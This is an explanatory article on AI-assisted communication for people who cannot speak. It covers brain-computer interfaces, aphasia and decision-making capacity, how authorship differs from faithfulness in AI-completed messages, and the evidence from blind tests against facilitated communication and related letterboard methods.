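# AI systems speaking on behalf of people with diminished capacity to communicate

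## People who cannot speak for themselves and what AI does for them

Many people cannot speak, or cannot speak clearly enough for strangers to understand them, because of conditions such as stroke, cerebral palsy and motor neurone disease. People have long used gestures, picture books and alphabet boards to communicate instead and, since the 1970s, portable machines that talk. Clinicians call all of these methods augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), meaning anything that supplements or replaces speech. A speech-generating device is an electronic form of AAC that says aloud what the person selects, types or signals.

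Developers are now adding AI to these devices and building new ones around it. Some systems do little more than turn a person's signal into words. Others finish the person's sentences, and researchers are also working on programs that estimate what someone who gives no signal at all would say. Whether a system serves the person it speaks for depends on what stops that person from speaking and how much of the message the system supplies.

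### Speaking, using language and deciding

Saying something requires working muscles, command of language and the ability to decide what to say. Illness can take away any one of these and leave the others intact, and onlookers often mistake one loss for another.

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells driving the muscles, takes away the ability to produce speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a paralysed man with ALS who joined the trial in 2023, aged 45. He could communicate about 7 words a minute by speaking to listeners practised in interpreting his speech, and about 6 by typing with a head-operated mouse. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements, and software now turns the activity there into text as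 he tries to talk. Over nearly two years he used the system at home, with no researchers present, for more than 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words a minute. He needed no help with language or judgment, gave his own written consent to the trial, and holds a full-time job.

Locked-in syndrome is the more extreme version. Damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, leaves people awake and thinking but able only to blink and move their eyes up and down. In the total form, they lose even those movements. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* distinguishes the condition from coma and the vegetative state, which impair awareness, though the difference can be hard to see at the bedside. Norway's national registry counted 51 people with the syndrome in 2021, in a population of 5.5 million, but *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome*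 attributes the poor data elsewhere partly to misdiagnosis.

Aphasia impairs language itself, usually because of a stroke. *Using a multidisciplinary approach to reveal decision-making capacity within acute care* (Maxwell, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021) describes a 67-year-old woman in a Dublin hospital with Wernicke's aphasia. Her speech was fluent but full of invented words, she seemed not to understand what others said, and she did not know that she was making no sense. Staff recorded her as confused and suspected severe cognitive impairment, which they could not check because the standard tests depend on language. When she once said "church", somebody took her to the hospital chapel, where she became agitated. Her therapists then tried pictures, written choices and a personal word book, and watched her at everyday tasks. They found that she understood her condition and wanted to go home.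 She went home and lives there independently.

Laboratory tests can show the same split more clearly. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) describes S.A., a man who had lost much of the brain's language area. He could not name any of 60 pictures aloud. When asked to match a picture to a sentence whose two characters could swap roles, he did no better than chance. Yet he scored 36 out of 36 on a wordless reasoning test, and he correctly judged whether a drawing showed a plausible event 91% of the time, compared with about 96% for healthy people his age.

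Not everyone with aphasia reasons well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports poorer reasoning in people with more severe language loss, who cannot reliably match a single word to its picture. S.A. could match 60 of 66 spoken words to their pictures. The Dublin woman has a type of aphasia in which the paper's findings would suggest trouble with reasoning, yet she could still decide where to live. We can therefore conclude little from the diagnosis alone about whether someone can make decisions. *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia*, a review of how clinicians assess such patients, concludes that aphasia may in some cases hide the ability to decide without removing it.

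Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A person can lose it and still speak well. In *Changes in Cognition and Decision Making Capacity Following Brain Tumour Resection*, Veretennikoff, Walker and colleagues (2017) describe KG, a 73-year-old man they tested within two weeks of surgery. He was articulate and understood what others said, and an interviewer would probably have judged that he had capacity. But formal tests showed problems with memory and with some of the planning and control functions used in making decisions. Whether he lacked capacity would depend on the decision he had to make. In the research they review, up to half of patients with malignant glioma, a brain cancer, had impaired capacity to decide about treatment, although they could express a choice about as well as healthy people.

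Advanced dementia and coma are the most severe cases. As far as anyone can tell, a person in a coma is unaware and has no message for a device to recover. People with dementia can lose the capacity for some decisions and keep it for others. *The Use of Mental Capacity and Mental Health Laws*, a review, cites an English study that included 40 people with dementia, of whom one could decide about treatment and around a quarter could decide about going into hospital.

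When someone lacks capacity for a decision, another human has to make it, such as a relative, friend, carer or clinician. This surrogate can follow one of two standards. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate decides as the person would have decided. Under best interests, the surrogate decides what is best for the person, taking the person's wishes and values into account. The two standards can lead to opposite decisions about hospital care for someone who spent her life avoiding hospitals. Neither standard applies to the man with ALS or to the Dublin woman's wish to go home, because both could decide for themselves.

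### The speed gap

Most of the demand for AI in this field comes from how slowly people communicate through assistive devices. People speak at about 125 to 185 words a minute. *Telling tales* (Waller, 2018) reports 8 to 10 words a minute for people who pick letters or symbols directly on a device, and 12 to 18 at best with word prediction and abbreviations. People who cannot point may have to use scanning, in which the device highlights each row of the keyboard in turn, then each item in the chosen row, and the person presses a single switch to select. Scanning yields about 2 words a minute.

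*Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*, a systematic review of 39 studies by Koester and Arthanat, found average speeds of 12.5 words a minute on a physical keyboard, 4.2 on an on-screen keyboard controlled with a cursor, and 1.7 by scanning. The slowest person using a scanning keyboard typed about one word every two minutes.

A ten-word reply takes 40 seconds at 15 words a minute and five minutes at 2 words a minute. Waller notes that a pause of more than three seconds is awkward in ordinary conversation. The conversation moves on, and people who use AAC adapt by saying less, often only a word or two at a time. Slowness is also one reason people give up their devices. Anything that produces more words per keystroke therefore appeals to users as much as to manufacturers.

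### Conveying, completing and estimating

AI does three different jobs for people in this position, and the risk of misrepresenting them rises from one to the next.

The safest use of AI is to convey a signal that the person gives. For example, when an ALS patient with an implant tries to say a sentence, the software works out which sentence it was and shows it on a screen. He supplies the whole message and can see whether the sentence is correct.

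Completing a message that the person starts is riskier. Devices have long offered likely next letters and words. In *It's Complicated*, a paper on designing and evaluating AI in communication aids, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) describe the long-standing ambition to predict whole utterances. Newer systems might do so by drawing on the user's past writing, nearby conversation, or a camera's view of the room. The person types a word or two and chooses among finished sentences. Much of what the listener then hears was written by the system and only approved by the person.

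Such systems run on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it and repeats until it has a sentence or a page. Early versions counted short sequences of words. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, use neural networks and can take account of long passages and instructions, which makes their writing coherent. But they can take account of the person's intention only as far as the input reveals it. Someone at a party who types "I want to" may mean "go home" and be offered "thank everyone for coming". The suggestion is fluent, but that is no evidence that the person meant it. The model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, few of whom used AAC, and normally from nothing written by the person now typing.

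The riskiest use of AI is estimating what a person who gives no signal would say. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, simulated a communication aid that listens to the other speaker and answers without any input from its user. ChatGPT chatted pleasantly and at full speed about rain and a planned pub crawl, but its replies contained none of the user's opinions about the weather or pubs and none of their turns of phrase. The medical counterpart is the preference predictor, a model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose.

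A system that conveys a person's words may also partly complete them. The implant's software turns brain activity into speech sounds, then uses language models to find the most likely sentence that fits them. The more ambiguous the signal, the more the result depends on what people in general tend to say.

Not every job suits every impairment, either. A person who has lost only speech can check what the machine produces. A person with aphasia may know what she means and still be unable to judge whether a finished sentence says it, because judging it requires the language ability that is impaired. When a person has lost the capacity to make decisions, a "yes" may not amount to a decision even if the machine conveys it perfectly.

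### Authorship and faithfulness

An output's authorship and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Authorship is who determined the message's content, regardless of who or what worded it. Faithfulness is how closely the output matches what the person means, or would choose if they were able to.

A message can come from the right person and still misrepresent what they meant. The man with the implant rates each decoded sentence, and he marked "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct". He alone decided what to say, but the decoder got part of it wrong. The Dublin woman's "church" may be another example. The word was her own, but her agitation in the chapel suggests that it did not express the wish that staff read into it.

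In a second simulation, Griffiths and colleagues gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City, and asked it to speak for her. It produced friendly remarks on each subject. If the profile is accurate, every remark could be true of her, but the model and whoever wrote the profile determined what she would say.

*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model trained on seven months of messages from the paper's lead author, who has relied on augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) for more than a decade. Over three months of daily use, the model sometimes suggested intimate details of his life at the wrong moment, when he had not chosen to bring them up.

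Whether authorship or accuracy matters more depends on what the message is for. Consent, a promise or an accusation counts only if the person made it, so a correct guess that a patient would agree to surgery is not the patient's consent. When a surrogate uses substituted judgment, deciding as the person would have decided, the person can no longer make their own statement on the matter. A faithful estimate is then the most anyone can offer, provided that nobody presents it as the person's own words.

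Suggestions that a person accepts fall in between. Griffiths and colleagues see an important ethical difference between a user who understands a generated message and chooses it, and one who does not understand what the system is producing. By the definition above, the first user is the author even though the model generated every word. The user must have a real choice, though, and Weinberg and colleagues point out that for people who type slowly, rejecting or editing a suggestion often takes far more effort than accepting it. A tap on "speak" is good evidence of authorship from someone who could easily have typed something else, but weaker evidence from someone who produces two words a minute.

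### Why mistakes are hard to see

The best protection against a wrong message is a person who can say that it is wrong. The man with the implant does this regularly. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated about 53% as exactly right, corrected another 13% himself, accepted 26% as mostly right and marked the remaining 8% or so as incorrect. One of the incorrect sentences, known to be an error only because he could report it, was "we were to understand or figure out in that moment". It is a little odd, but a visitor reading it on the screen would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

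Some people cannot reliably confirm or correct what an AI says for them. The Dublin woman did object when people misunderstood her, but she did so through irritation and aggression, which are easily taken for symptoms. She was also unaware of her own errors, so her nod to a sentence on a screen would have been weak evidence that it expressed what she meant. A person in a coma cannot object at all, so the AI's words can only be checked against what that person said or wrote before.

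Listeners are a poor second safeguard because they give credit for fluent speech. For *Difficult Capacity Cases*, Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 hospital psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand about the patients they had found hardest to assess. Several described people who could "talk a good game" but could not follow through on what they said, typically because of alcohol-related brain damage or certain dementias. Short assessments, and assessments by non-specialists, tended to miss the problem. The psychiatrists got further by comparing what the patient said with what the patient did. A device that turns two chosen words into a polished paragraph could create the same false impression of anyone who uses it.

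The bias also works against people. Veretennikoff and colleagues compared KG with JD, a woman who spoke little and struggled for names but understood well. She also had memory and planning problems, but an interviewer would probably have judged her incapable because of her speech. Frisch and colleagues warn of a similar injustice with AI, in which conversation partners wrongly assume that the machine is deciding the content and stop listening to the person. Distrusting all AI-assisted speech would silence people who chose every word themselves. Trusting all of it is also dangerous, as facilitated communication showed. In that technique, a helper supports a disabled person's hand over a keyboard, and blinded tests found that the messages overwhelmingly came from the helpers.

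## Facilitated communication

Rosemary Crossley, an Australian teacher, devised facilitated communication (FC) in the 1970s for people with cerebral palsy, autism and other conditions that keep them from speaking. Many of them could not control their hands well enough to sign or to work the communication aids of the time, so Crossley had a helper steady their hand while they pointed to letters. Douglas Biklen, an education professor at Syracuse University, introduced the method to the United States around 1990. According to Baker's *Facilitated Communication*, thousands of people then took workshops and bought equipment, and children with no known language skills began to type poetry and solve complex maths problems.

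The helper, called a facilitator, usually sits beside or behind the person and supports the hand, wrist or arm so that the index finger sticks out. The finger goes to a letter on a keyboard or a printed copy of one, and the facilitator draws the arm back before the next letter. Trainers warn facilitators not to influence the choice of letter.

According to Skeptic magazine, supporters also argued that the method worked because many people thought to have severe learning difficulties have normal or better intelligence, but a movement disorder stops them from speaking or using their hands reliably. Some people with ALS or locked-in syndrome are in that position, but doctors have evidence of their abilities that doesn't come from a communication device, often from decades of ordinary life. FC's supporters inferred the hidden intelligence from the typing itself, so their theory depended on the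 method being reliable.

People who saw the typing every day found the evidence strong. In 1991 Biklen and colleagues described 22 people whose writing was far better than their parents and teachers expected. They took six things as signs that the writing was genuine: distinctive typing errors, phonetic spellings, unusual phrases, individual ways of moving, varying degrees of independence, and facts that the facilitator did not seem to know. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, reply that two people moving one hand could be enough to produce odd spellings and phrases. Only facts unknown to the facilitator would be good evidence, and nobody had controlled what the facilitators knew.

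The messages could also seem to answer doubts about who wrote them. One such doubt arose because people typed well with some helpers and not with others. A Finnish boy, asked about this through his facilitator, typed, "I want to be sure that I will be understood right." This answer would convince anyone who already believed the boy was the author.

### How helpers write without knowing it

Most facilitators were sincere, and hundreds reported a strong impression that the words came from the other person. The usual explanation is the ideomotor effect, in which thinking about a movement leads someone to make it without intending to or noticing. The same effect helps explain why the pointer on a Ouija board spells out words even though everyone touching it denies pushing it.

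The classic example of unnoticed cueing is Clever Hans, a horse that the German trainer Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. Investigators found that von Osten leaned forward when he asked a question and straightened up when Hans reached the right number, and that Hans was responding to this movement. Von Osten denied influencing Hans even after they explained the cue to him.

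*Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003), a set of five experiments, argues that ideomotor movements alone are too small and brief to account for whole paragraphs of typing. It suggests that facilitators choose letters much as anyone who types does, but lack the sense of having chosen them. People normally work out who is acting from three clues: whose body moves, what they feel in their own muscles, and whether they had the thought before the act. When two hands move together, the first clue disappears. The second is weak even under normal conditions, and facilitators can discount the third if they expect the other person to be thinking the same thing.

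The first two experiments tested whether people can stop their knowledge from guiding their answers. Students heard yes-or-no questions and were told to answer them at random. Some questions were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and others were obscure. Random answers would be right about half the time on both. The 64 students in the first experiment got 82% of the easy questions and 54% of the obscure ones right. Travellers waiting for trains in Boston got 90% of the easy questions and 49% of the obscure ones right. In the second experiment, neither a $50 prize for the most random answers nor a two-second time limit made a significant difference. Students competing for the prize thought they had got 52% right, but they had got 64% right.

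The other three experiments added a partner. The student placed two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a second person, secretly working with the experimenters, rested two fingers on top. The experimenter told the student to feel for tiny muscle movements and press the key the partner wanted. The student heard the questions through headphones, while the partner heard only question numbers and a prompt to answer, and so had nothing to contribute. The 19 students in the first of these experiments still got 87% of the easy questions right. On average they credited the partner with 36% of the influence over the answers, and none put it at zero.

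Students' belief in FC affected how much credit they gave the partner, but not how accurately they answered. Before the fourth experiment, half of the 66 students watched a film that presented FC as an accepted method and half watched one that debunked it. Both groups answered the easy questions equally well. Those who saw the favourable film credited the partner with 41% of the influence, compared with 24% among the others, and were more likely to report feeling a pulse in the partner's finger just before they pressed a key. In the fifth experiment, some students tried to empathise with the partner without touching them. They were as accurate as the students who touched the partner, and gave the partner 32% of the credit compared with 43%, a difference just short of statistical significance.

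These experiments reproduce FC only in part. The students pressed one of two keys instead of composing sentences, and they usually gave themselves most of the credit, whereas working facilitators tend to credit the other person with everything. Wegner and colleagues think that seeing sensible words appear on a screen strengthens this belief over time. They also cite facilitators who type the first letters of a word to get the person started, or finish a phrase once they think they have the gist, much as a language model does. Many such small decisions could add up to a long message.

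### Hiding the answer from the helper

To find out who wrote a message, a tester has to control what the facilitator knows. In a message-passing test, the tester gives a piece of information to the disabled person but not to the facilitator, then checks whether it appears in the typing.

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz published the best-known test of FC in 1993. They worked at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, where staff were using FC with 25 autistic people. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an account on a website run by critics of FC, quotes the researchers as starting "with every expectation" of confirming that the communication was real. They chose the 12 people who typed best and nine facilitators who firmly believed in the method. Nine of the 12 were known for typing full sentences or holding long conversations. In the test, they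 were asked to type the names of everyday objects shown in pictures.

The test had three conditions. In one, the person saw a picture that the facilitator could not see, then typed with the usual support. In another, the person typed without physical contact, although the facilitator could still encourage them. In the third, the person and the facilitator each looked at a picture at the same time, and the pictures were the same on some trials and different on others.

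Judges unfamiliar with facilitated communication scored the answers. In 180 trials, they found no clearly correct name for the picture the disabled person had seen. Saloviita and colleagues note that pairs did succeed when both people saw the same picture, so the 180 presumably excludes those trials. Nobody could do the task without help, according to the study's abstract, reproduced on SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts* page. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the pictures the facilitators had seen.

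The best evidence that facilitators write the messages comes from trials in which the facilitator and the person typing were shown different pictures. Nervousness, tiredness or trouble finding a word could explain why a person types nothing sensible, but not why they type the name of a picture that only the facilitator has seen.

In another 1993 study, Eberlin and colleagues tested 21 autistic people before FC, at the start of it, and after 20 hours of training. Some facilitators reported new abilities along the way. But when a screen kept the facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions, none of the participants showed any unexpected ability to read, write or communicate, even after the training.

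### Every regular user in two Finnish schools

Supporters could still object that researchers had tested the wrong people or frightened them, and Saloviita and colleagues set out to answer both objections. In a Finnish city of about 200,000 people, they found the only two schools that used FC regularly, and they tested all 11 children who used it there. The children were aged 7 to 15, had diagnoses of autism, Down syndrome or severe intellectual disability, and had used FC for one to three years. School staff considered six of them to be of normal or superior intelligence, largely because of what they typed.

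The researchers kept the testing conditions as familiar as possible. The tester was the school's speech therapist, who already knew the children. Most sessions took place in her usual room, with classroom assistants whom the schools regarded as their best facilitators. Instead of using screens, the therapist held papers out of the facilitator's view or asked the facilitator to close their eyes briefly. She accepted approximate spellings and related words, and stopped when a child or facilitator seemed uncomfortable.

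| Task | What the facilitator could see | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming unfamiliar objects | The object | 33 of 36 |
| Naming familiar objects | Nothing (eyes closed) | 1 of 41 |
| Naming the same familiar objects | The object | 30 of 36 |
| Naming pictures | A different picture | 0 of 34 |
| Describing pictures | A loosely related word | 0 of 35 |
| Copying written words | The same words | 18 of 28 |
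| Copying written words | Different words | 2 of 72 |
| Typing their own name | Nothing, including the keyboard | 0 of 8 |

Overall, the typed answers were correct in 81 of 100 trials when the facilitator knew the answer, and in 3 of 190 when the facilitator did not know it or could not see the keyboard. Two of those three were only partly correct. In the third, the child typed "pocket knife", an object the facilitator had seen in earlier rounds, just after typing the same answer for a ball.

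The wrong answers show that the words were coming from the facilitators. When the child and facilitator had seen different pictures or words, 62 of 141 answers included something from what the facilitator had seen. In one task, the children saw a rabbit asleep in a cage and the facilitators saw only the word "sleeps". One child typed that a girl was asleep in bed and it was night, and no child mentioned a rabbit. In the name-writing task, the therapist quietly turned the printed keyboard face down while the facilitator's eyes were closed. Two children turned it back over, and the others kept tapping the blank side.

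Two of the children could write a little by themselves, but did worse with a facilitator. A ten-year-old girl, shown a picture of a teddy bear eating honey, wrote those words on her own with only a space missing. With a facilitator who did not know what was in the picture, she produced strings of nonsense. A boy of the same age could write his name with a pen, but when he typed it with a facilitator whose eyes were closed, none of its five letters appeared.

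Test anxiety and problems with finding words are poor explanations for these results, because either would have affected both rounds. In the same room, with the same adults, the children named the familiar objects correctly 83% of the time when the facilitator could see the objects and 2% of the time when the facilitator could not. Eight of the ten children tested could point to all ten pictures without help, which counts against some supporters' claim that FC users have a movement disorder that prevents them from pointing.

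The study has gaps. One girl refused to type and answered aloud, so there are no FC results for her, and the researchers excused another after the first task because her mother valued the messages highly. The scorers knew which condition they were scoring, but an outsider who did not know agreed with them on 99% of the answers checked. Crossley considered it essential to look steadily at the keyboard, and none of the children did so while a facilitator held their hand, so a supporter could say that the schools were doing FC badly. Saloviita and colleagues reply that studies favourable to FC rarely check this. After hearing the results, one school stopped using FC and the other carried on.

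### Reviews and professional bodies

Results of studies of facilitated communication (FC) depend heavily on the method used. Mostert's 2001 review of studies from 1995 to 1999 found no support for FC in any controlled test where the facilitator did not know the answer. All the favourable findings came from studies where the facilitator had access to it. Saloviita and colleagues found the same division in later work. One case study reported that an FC user looked towards the letters he was pointing to more often than chance would predict, but he had failed the message-passing tasks and could not show that he could read or write alone.

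The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, the field's main professional body, commissioned *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014) to settle its position on facilitated communication. The review judged authorship only on controlled experiments and concluded that facilitators write the messages. The society then declined to support the technique as a valid form of communication. In 2018, Hemsley and colleagues searched for studies published since the review and found no new evidence that disabled people wrote the messages.

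The American Psychological Association, in a summary quoted by the New England Skeptical Society, says that well-meaning facilitators were unknowingly answering the questions themselves. In two position statements, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association discourages speech therapists from teaching people to type or point to letters with assistance, and warns against believing information that comes from such methods.

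A few researchers still defend FC. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* cites studies of language and finger movement as grounds for reassessing it. One of these, *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, is a case report that used motion sensors and reported that an autistic man contributed actively to the typing. Even if he did, moving his own finger does not show that he chose the letters. Motion sensors could also miss a change in the pressure of a helper's grip.

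### What false messages did to people

Some of the messages accused people of crimes. According to Baker, about 8% of children who used FC typed that someone had sexually abused them, and they made these claims only with a facilitator. In the early 1990s, Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, was the facilitator for Betsy Wheaton, a teenager who could not speak. Messages they typed together accused Wheaton's family of sexual abuse, and the authorities removed her from her home. Howard Shane, a communication specialist from Boston, then showed the two of them different pictures, and the typed answers named the ones Boynton had seen. Saloviita and colleagues cite Boynton's 2012 account as evidence that facilitators do not know they are writing the messages and are surprised to find out.

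Facilitators have also attributed consent to disabled people who had not given it. Anna Stubblefield, a professor at Rutgers University, used FC to argue that a severely impaired man known as D.J., who could not speak, had agreed to sex with her. A New Jersey jury convicted her of sexual assault. jkancir's *The Plastic Letter Board* recounts that an appeal court ordered a new trial in 2017 because the trial judge had barred her from using FC evidence in her defence. She later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

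Most of the harm was less dramatic. Wheeler and colleagues pointed out that carers may act on typed requests about where someone lives or what medication they take, so a facilitator who unknowingly writes the request makes the decision. The method can also obscure what people express in other ways. Four of the 11 Finnish children sometimes resisted it, by force or by spitting and kicking, but staff went by the fluent typing and carried on. Facilitators have also spoken for people whose awareness was in doubt, such as Rom Houben, a Belgian man whom doctors had long thought to be in a vegetative state.

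### Letterboards that nobody touches

Facilitated communication with a supported hand has given way to methods in which the helper does not touch the person. The best known are the rapid prompting method and spelling to communicate. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, a partner holds or repositions a letterboard, stencil or keyboard while an autistic person points to letters on it. In the rapid prompting method, the partner may also give spoken or physical prompts. Soma Mukhopadhyay created that method after teaching her autistic son Tito to write and type independently more than 30 years ago, according to *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer.

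Without hand contact, the helper has one less way to steer the message but can still move the board, gesture or speak, often without meaning to. The horse Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic just by responding to changes in his trainer's posture. Helpers could also influence the message by deciding which taps to count as letters.

The methods are spreading. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* cites a count of more than 20 advocacy groups and over 100 clinics and schools. In April 2026 *Upward Bound*, a novel credited to an autistic man whose mother holds his letterboard, became a bestseller. In January 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several advocates of these methods, including two people who do not speak, to the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which advises the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes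 the committee as a 20-member panel made up largely of parents who blame vaccines for their children's autism. At its first public meeting, on April 28, the committee passed a resolution calling "robust" communication programmes essential for autistic people. KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* reports that Bonker, one of the two non-speaking members, supplied some of the resolution's wording and has urged the health department to support training in assisted spelling.

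Very little research has tested who writes these messages. Schlosser, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, looked for experiments that could show who the author was. The Transmitter reports that they found 5,856 publications mentioning the methods, none of which met their criteria. An earlier search by Schlosser's team had found no such test among 108 studies of rapid prompting. In 2018, researchers tested a mother and her son with and without blinding and found no evidence that he was communicating. The mother withdrew her consent before publication, saying that the study had compromised her identity.

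Schlosser and colleagues conclude that people should stop using these methods, or not start, until someone has tested them properly. A lack of tests does not normally show that a method fails, but *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free*, a post on a critics' website, argues that this case is different because there is strong evidence against a closely related method and because acting on words that a person never chose does harm. That is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on those who use the methods, but it does not show that every speller's messages come from the helper.

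Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) criticizes the review for excluding studies of language, eye movements and finger movements, and points out that the reviewers predicted few or no results before they began. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, compares the review to studying what babies understand about hidden objects by counting only recent studies of whether six-month-olds reach for them. That would miss decades of good evidence from other methods. The comparison is fair only if other methods can also identify who chose the words, and Jaswal says his own research can do this.

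### What eye movements can show

*Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020) studied nine young adults who had used letterboards for at least two and a quarter years. The same assistant worked with all nine, reading an article aloud, holding up the board and asking 24 questions while a head-mounted camera recorded where the participant was looking. The participants pointed to about one letter a second, and 94% of the letters were correct for the words they spelled. They looked at the board more than 90% of the time. On average they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, which is more than random glances would explain. They typically looked at a letter about half a second before pointing to it.

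Jaswal and colleagues mainly argue that cueing would be slower and produce more mistakes. For each letter, the assistant would have to signal one of 26 options, and the participant would have to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it. They also found that participants, like fluent typists, paused before new words and moved faster between common pairs of letters such as "nt" than between rare ones such as "tn".

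These results make it unlikely that the participants were just holding out a finger while someone moved the board beneath it, but they do not show who composed the answers. People who have practised with an assistant for years may learn to follow slight cues quickly, and they would also look at a letter before touching it if they were following a cue. The pauses and the speed on common letter pairs could come from the assistant's knowledge of spelling. Keeping the assistant out of the room while the article was read and the questions were asked would have helped to show whether the participants were composing answers or following cues.

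Katharine Beals, a critic of these methods at Drexel University, raises a different objection in The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research*. Eight of the nine participants could speak in short phrases or sentences, so she asks why they could not say aloud what they could spell. This is weaker evidence, because some people have a disorder that specifically affects speech production. Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Jaswal avoided message-passing tests partly because an unfamiliar setting might make autistic people anxious, yet he had his participants wear a camera on their heads.

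### Are blind tests unfair?

Jaswal and colleagues give a better reason than nerves for distrusting message-passing tests, which is that a person might be able to spell and still not understand what the test requires. Children who do not speak miss the years of practice that speaking children get in telling adults things the adults do not know, and letterboard lessons begin with material that the assistant already knows.

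This is a good reason to explain the task carefully, rehearse it and test more than once, and we can infer little about what a person understands from a single failure. But a person who fails for this reason should produce blanks or mistakes, and in the FC tests the typed answer was often what the helper had seen. Users of these methods also supposedly tell their helpers things the helpers don't know every day, such as that they are in pain or have made a plan. Most of the evidence, though, comes from people whose hands were supported, and researchers have yet to run a sizeable controlled test with letterboard users.

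Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, a commentary published in January, that more message-passing studies were "not what we have in mind" and that a randomised trial would be premature. They argued that the failed tests do not rule out assisted typing as a way of teaching people to type alone, and said they know people who learned that way, sometimes over many years. Beals, Hemsley and colleagues (2026) disputed the commentary in a letter, *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics in *Independent typers exist*.

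Both sides could be partly right. Someone who types with nobody holding the board or sitting where they could give cues is the author of what they type, however they learned. Their success does not show who wrote the messages typed while they were learning, or who is writing the messages of people who still need a partner. It also does not show that the assisted lessons taught them to type, because some might have learned without them.

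David Amaral, the autism researcher who invited the January commentary as a journal editor, believes that some autistic people may benefit, especially those who go on to spell independently, and would like researchers to use several methods to identify them. Unlike Jaswal, he considers message passing a very reasonable test, provided that researchers try it on enough people to see whether it works for some and not for others. Helen Tager-Flusberg, an autism researcher at Boston University and a critic of these methods, has co-written a study suggesting that about a quarter of non-speaking autistic people understand more language than they can express, so the group Amaral describes may exist and be fairly large.

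Amaral's confidence comes partly from meeting letterboard users at a conference and seeing little sign of manipulation, an impression he calls anecdotal. Finnish parents and teachers had the same impression after years of daily contact. A large study would show how common genuine authorship is, but a family or school needs to know whether one particular person is the author. The same test can be run with just that person and their partner, both when the partner knows the answer and when the partner doesn't.

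Researchers have already had to judge whether particular people wrote the messages attributed to them. For a 2023 meeting organised by part of the US National Institutes of Health, Connie Kasari of the University of California, Los Angeles, checked this for two people who type. She held long online conversations with them without a facilitator. Howard Shane resigned from the group anyway and called for a double-blind test. Stephen Camarata, a speech scientist at Vanderbilt University, called for a standard procedure for checking authorship, and said that scientific meetings should disclose the procedure, as they commonly disclose conflicts of interest.

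If someone fails such a test, they still need a way to communicate. *Safeguarding the communication rights of minimally- or non-speaking people* (Hemsley, Beals and colleagues, 2025) advises professionals to offer forms of AAC that the person can use without a helper controlling the message. For the Finnish girl who could write about a teddy bear eating honey, that could have started with letting her type by herself.

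## Establishing a reliable yes or no and the capacity to decide

A communication system has to start from something the person can do on purpose, even if it is only a blink. A dependable yes and no is enough to begin with, because the person can then spell anything by choosing one letter at a time.

### Finding a response the person controls

Clinicians start with whatever movement the person has left. In locked-in syndrome that usually means blinking and looking up. Other people can squeeze a hand, move a toe or press a switch. The clinician asks for the movement several times at irregular intervals, and watches for it during equally long periods without a request. People often blink and twitch without meaning to, so the movement counts as a response only if it comes more often after a request than without one.

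The next step is to assign one movement to "yes" and a different one to "no". If the person can make only one movement, someone can say "yes" and "no" aloud in turn and ask the person to move at the one they mean. This is better than treating stillness as "no", because a sleeping person would appear to answer "no" to every question.

The person must also be able to repeat the movement for as long as a conversation lasts. Rom Houben, who spent 23 years with a diagnosis of vegetative state, could press a switch with his right foot. But Dworschak (2010), in *Rettung für die Verschütteten*, reports that spasms made it hard for Houben to lift his foot off the switch again.

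People in a vegetative state are awake but show no awareness, while minimally conscious people show some. According to *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, non-expert teams may misdiagnose up to 40% of minimally conscious patients as vegetative. Specialist teams use a standard bedside examination, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which includes spoken commands and simple yes-or-no questions about the patient's situation.

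If researchers find no movement, they can look for a response in the brain. They can record electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), measure blood flow in a scanner, or implant electrodes. The same checks apply to these signals and matter more, because nobody at the bedside can see whether the person responded.

### Questions with known answers

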